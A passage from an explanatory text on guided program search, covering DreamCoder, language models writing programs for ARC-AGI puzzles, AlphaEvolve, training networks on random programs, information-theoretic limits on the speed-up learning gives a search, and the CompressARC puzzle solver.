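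These figures don't include training the network, which took 3.5 billion steps, about 530 times as many as the search used on all 1,000 levels. Orseau and colleagues point out that in 3.5 billion steps, an unguided search that didn't recognise repeated positions would cover a single level only to a depth of 16 moves. However, LAMA, a planner that needs no training, solved every level by searching only 3.2 million positions. It uses general rules of thumb that people designed for planning problems.

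### A language that grows

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) learns both a guide for its search and the programming language it searches in. It repeats three phases. First, it searches for programs that solve its tasks, guided by a neural network that takes each task's examples as input. Next, it finds code that recurs in its solutions and adds it to a library as new functions, choosing the additions that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions rewritten with it. Finally, it trains the network on its own solutions and on "dreams", which are random programs written in the current language.

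Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the search as

breadth ^ depth,

where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each choice. Suppose there are 20 choices at each step. A program of 32 function calls is then one of about 4 × 10^41, but a program of five calls is one of only 3.2 million. If the network also reduces the 20 choices to four plausible ones, 1,024 candidates remain. The library shortens programs at the price of more functions to choose from, and the network makes up for this.

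In one test, DreamCoder worked on 109 tasks with lists of numbers and built a library of around 20 operations. After six cycles, it found a sorting program with five function calls in less than 10 minutes. The program takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It does this with a library function that finds the n-th largest number by calling simpler learned functions. Written in the original language, the program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years.

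DreamCoder didn't have to find all 32 calls at once because it had already found parts of the program while solving easier tasks. This is learning by stages again, with the stages spread over different tasks, so it depends on tasks that lead up to the hard one, and people chose those tasks.

### Language models that write programs

A language model trained on code can guide program search as is, because it assigns a probability to each next token and therefore to every program. Ryan Greenblatt tried this in 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, including revisions of the most promising ones, and kept those that reproduced the examples. He solved about half of the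 public test puzzles.

A 500-character Python program takes up 4,000 bits as plain text, and choosing among 8,000 trials supplies only about 13 bits. Many programs solve the same puzzle, so the search didn't have to find one particular text, but the model still had to supply nearly all the information. Newer language models do far better on these puzzles.

A model can also learn from its own search. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer trained open models on programs the models had written for ARC-AGI puzzles. Even a wrong program was useful, because it correctly solves a different puzzle whose answers are the program's outputs. After several rounds, the system solved 52 per cent of the public test puzzles.

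Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) adds partial credit by scoring each program. People supply a starting program and an automatic scoring method. Language models then propose changes, and the system puts the best-scoring programs into later prompts for the models to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

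AlphaEvolve needs problems with an informative score. If a complete solution scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the system can't tell which partial solutions to improve and depends on the models' first guesses.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to asking language models for universal induction. A model receives a sequence and has to write the shortest program that prints it. The sequences came from audio, text, DNA and randomly generated programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on both the natural and the artificial sequences. Smaller models trained on artificial sequences compressed new ones better than earlier methods did, but this training helped little on natural data. These results suggest that a guide learned from one kind of program may be of little use for another, though we can't infer from them how well current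 models would do.

### Training on random programs

A network could learn from random programs instead of tasks that people chose. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to teach networks Solomonoff induction this way. They generated random programs for a simple universal machine with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol.

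The idea works because random programs produce outputs with the probabilities that M assigns, apart from the effect of the time limit. A predictor that minimises its average log loss on these outputs must therefore reproduce the predictions of a time-limited version of M. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the predictions approach Solomonoff's as the limits on time, program length and data increase. But the proof assumes that the network is large enough to represent the right predictions and that training finds them, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

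They trained five kinds of network, including transformers, in three sizes, each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences of at most 256 symbols. Since they couldn't calculate M, they compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss, based on a shortened version of the program that had produced each sequence. All the networks did better than this bound, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones. But the bound is loose, because M also includes all the other programs with the same output, so the comparison doesn't show how close the networks came to the optimum.

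A separate experiment used bit sequences in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The best possible predictor for these sequences is known, and the largest transformers and the largest LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) matched it. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on 15 standard tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

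The number of samples limits what such training can teach. The networks saw 64 million sequences, or about 2^26. If coin tosses choose the programs, a particular 26-bit program turns up about once in that many samples, and a particular 41-bit program has about a 1 in 34,000 chance of turning up at all. Grau-Moya and colleagues used a sampling method that produced interesting programs 137 times as often, as if those programs were about seven bits shorter. Random programs therefore teach a network mainly about programs so short that Levin search could find them too. Grau-Moya and colleagues also point out that text written by people suits the tasks people care about better than the output of random programs does.

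### How much the past can help

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give a general formula for the value of experience. They consider tasks whose solutions a computer can check, so that a search is certain to succeed eventually and learning only saves time. For a solver that searches as efficiently as its guide allows,

log2(speed-up) = bits needed to describe the solution before learning - bits needed afterwards.

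In the example at the start of this section, the difference is 100 - 20 = 80 bits, which makes the search 2^80 times faster. This difference is the information that the past data share with the new solution, as measured by the solver's own code. A hint speeds up the search in the same way, so ten bits of relevant advice in a prompt make it about 1,000 times faster.

They also derive a limit on this speed-up. If past data and new solutions are independent draws from the same source, past data can help only by revealing something about that source. The information they share therefore can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the source, apart from a constant. With a 50-bit source, no amount of data can speed up the search by a factor of more than about 2^50. A simpler source leaves less to learn from past data. If the source is M itself, which takes only a few lines to define, past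 data provide practically no speed-up.

This can be reconciled with the networks that learned from random programs, because the formula for the limit assumes an ideal solver that already has the machine's definition and can use it without effort. A new network has to learn how the machine works, as well as shortcuts for calculations that it has no time to carry out in full.

Ciphers are a clearer example of the same gap. A few hundred bits of a cipher's output determine its 128-bit key, so by the ideal measure they share 128 bits with the task of finding the key and could speed up the search by a factor of 2^128. But extracting those 128 bits from the output means finding the key, which takes up to 2^128 trials. The formula includes the speedup a solver gets from what it has learned, but not the computation needed to learn it.

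For human text, Achille and Soatto assume that the source has no finite description, because people can always refer to further facts. They rely on Hilberg's law, according to which the information shared by two neighbouring passages of n tokens grows like n^β, with β at about 0.8 for natural language. For a solution of T tokens and n tokens of training data, with n much larger than T, they get

log2(speed-up) ≈ T^β - β × T / n^(1-β).

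Ignoring constant factors, this gives 251 - 8 = 243 bits for T = 1,000 and n = 10^10. Longer solutions gain more from learning. The result holds only if the solution shares as much with the training data as one stretch of text shares with another. Achille and Soatto note that this condition fails when a model trained on general text has to answer specialist questions, since the facts it needs may be rare in its training data.

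### Who pays for the search

Training a model to guide program search can reduce the total computation even if the training itself takes an enormous amount. Levin search needs about 2^110 steps to find a 100-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps. The training run for Grok 4 took about 2^88.7 operations. If the resulting model assigned this program a probability of 2^-20, training and search together would take about 2.6 million times less computation than Levin search, even if nobody used the model for anything else. Each similar task after that would take about 2^30 steps.

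But this raises the same question about how the guide was found. A trained language model consists of billions of numbers, and finding them by blind search would take vastly longer than finding any 100-bit program. Training by gradient descent had to take little enough compute to be practical before any guide existed, so the guide can't be the reason it did.

Part of the explanation is that human text contains the results of earlier searches. Models don't have to discover the sorting method quicksort, because Tony Hoare did that around 1960 and many people have since explained it step by step. A model trained to predict such explanations is shown the correct next token at every step, which makes long procedures much easier to learn.

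Yet people can't have found those results by blind search either. If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had tested one program a second for 60 years, they would have tested about 2 × 10^20 programs, or 2^67. That is enough to find a 67-bit program, which is about eight typed characters. People must have had better methods, as Levin argued, and must have used experience, partial successes and observation of the world. An explanation that relies on human text therefore has to include how people found what they wrote down.

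### A puzzle solver without pretraining

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) helps show how much depends on earlier data, because its system, CompressARC, uses none. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with a randomly initialized network of about 76,000 parameters and trains it by gradient descent on that puzzle alone. The loss estimates how many bits it would take to describe the puzzle's grids using the network. After about 2,000 steps, the network's output for the missing grid is the answer.

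CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and about 35 per cent of the easier training puzzles, taking around 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card. Gradient descent can therefore find some rules from a handful of examples without pretraining, and looking for a short description is enough to make those rules work on a new grid.

However, Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge about the puzzles into the network's design. The network treats grids alike if they differ only by rotation, reflection or an exchange of colours, and it has built-in operations for passing information along rows, columns and diagonals. In terms of program search, they supplied a language in which the right rules are short.

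Program search with a suitable language did about as well. In 2020, Johan Sokrates Wind won the first competition on these puzzles with a program that tried combinations of his hand-written grid operations. It used no neural network and solved about 20 per cent of a hidden test set. The two systems faced different puzzles, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that gradient descent has an advantage once people have supplied the right building blocks.
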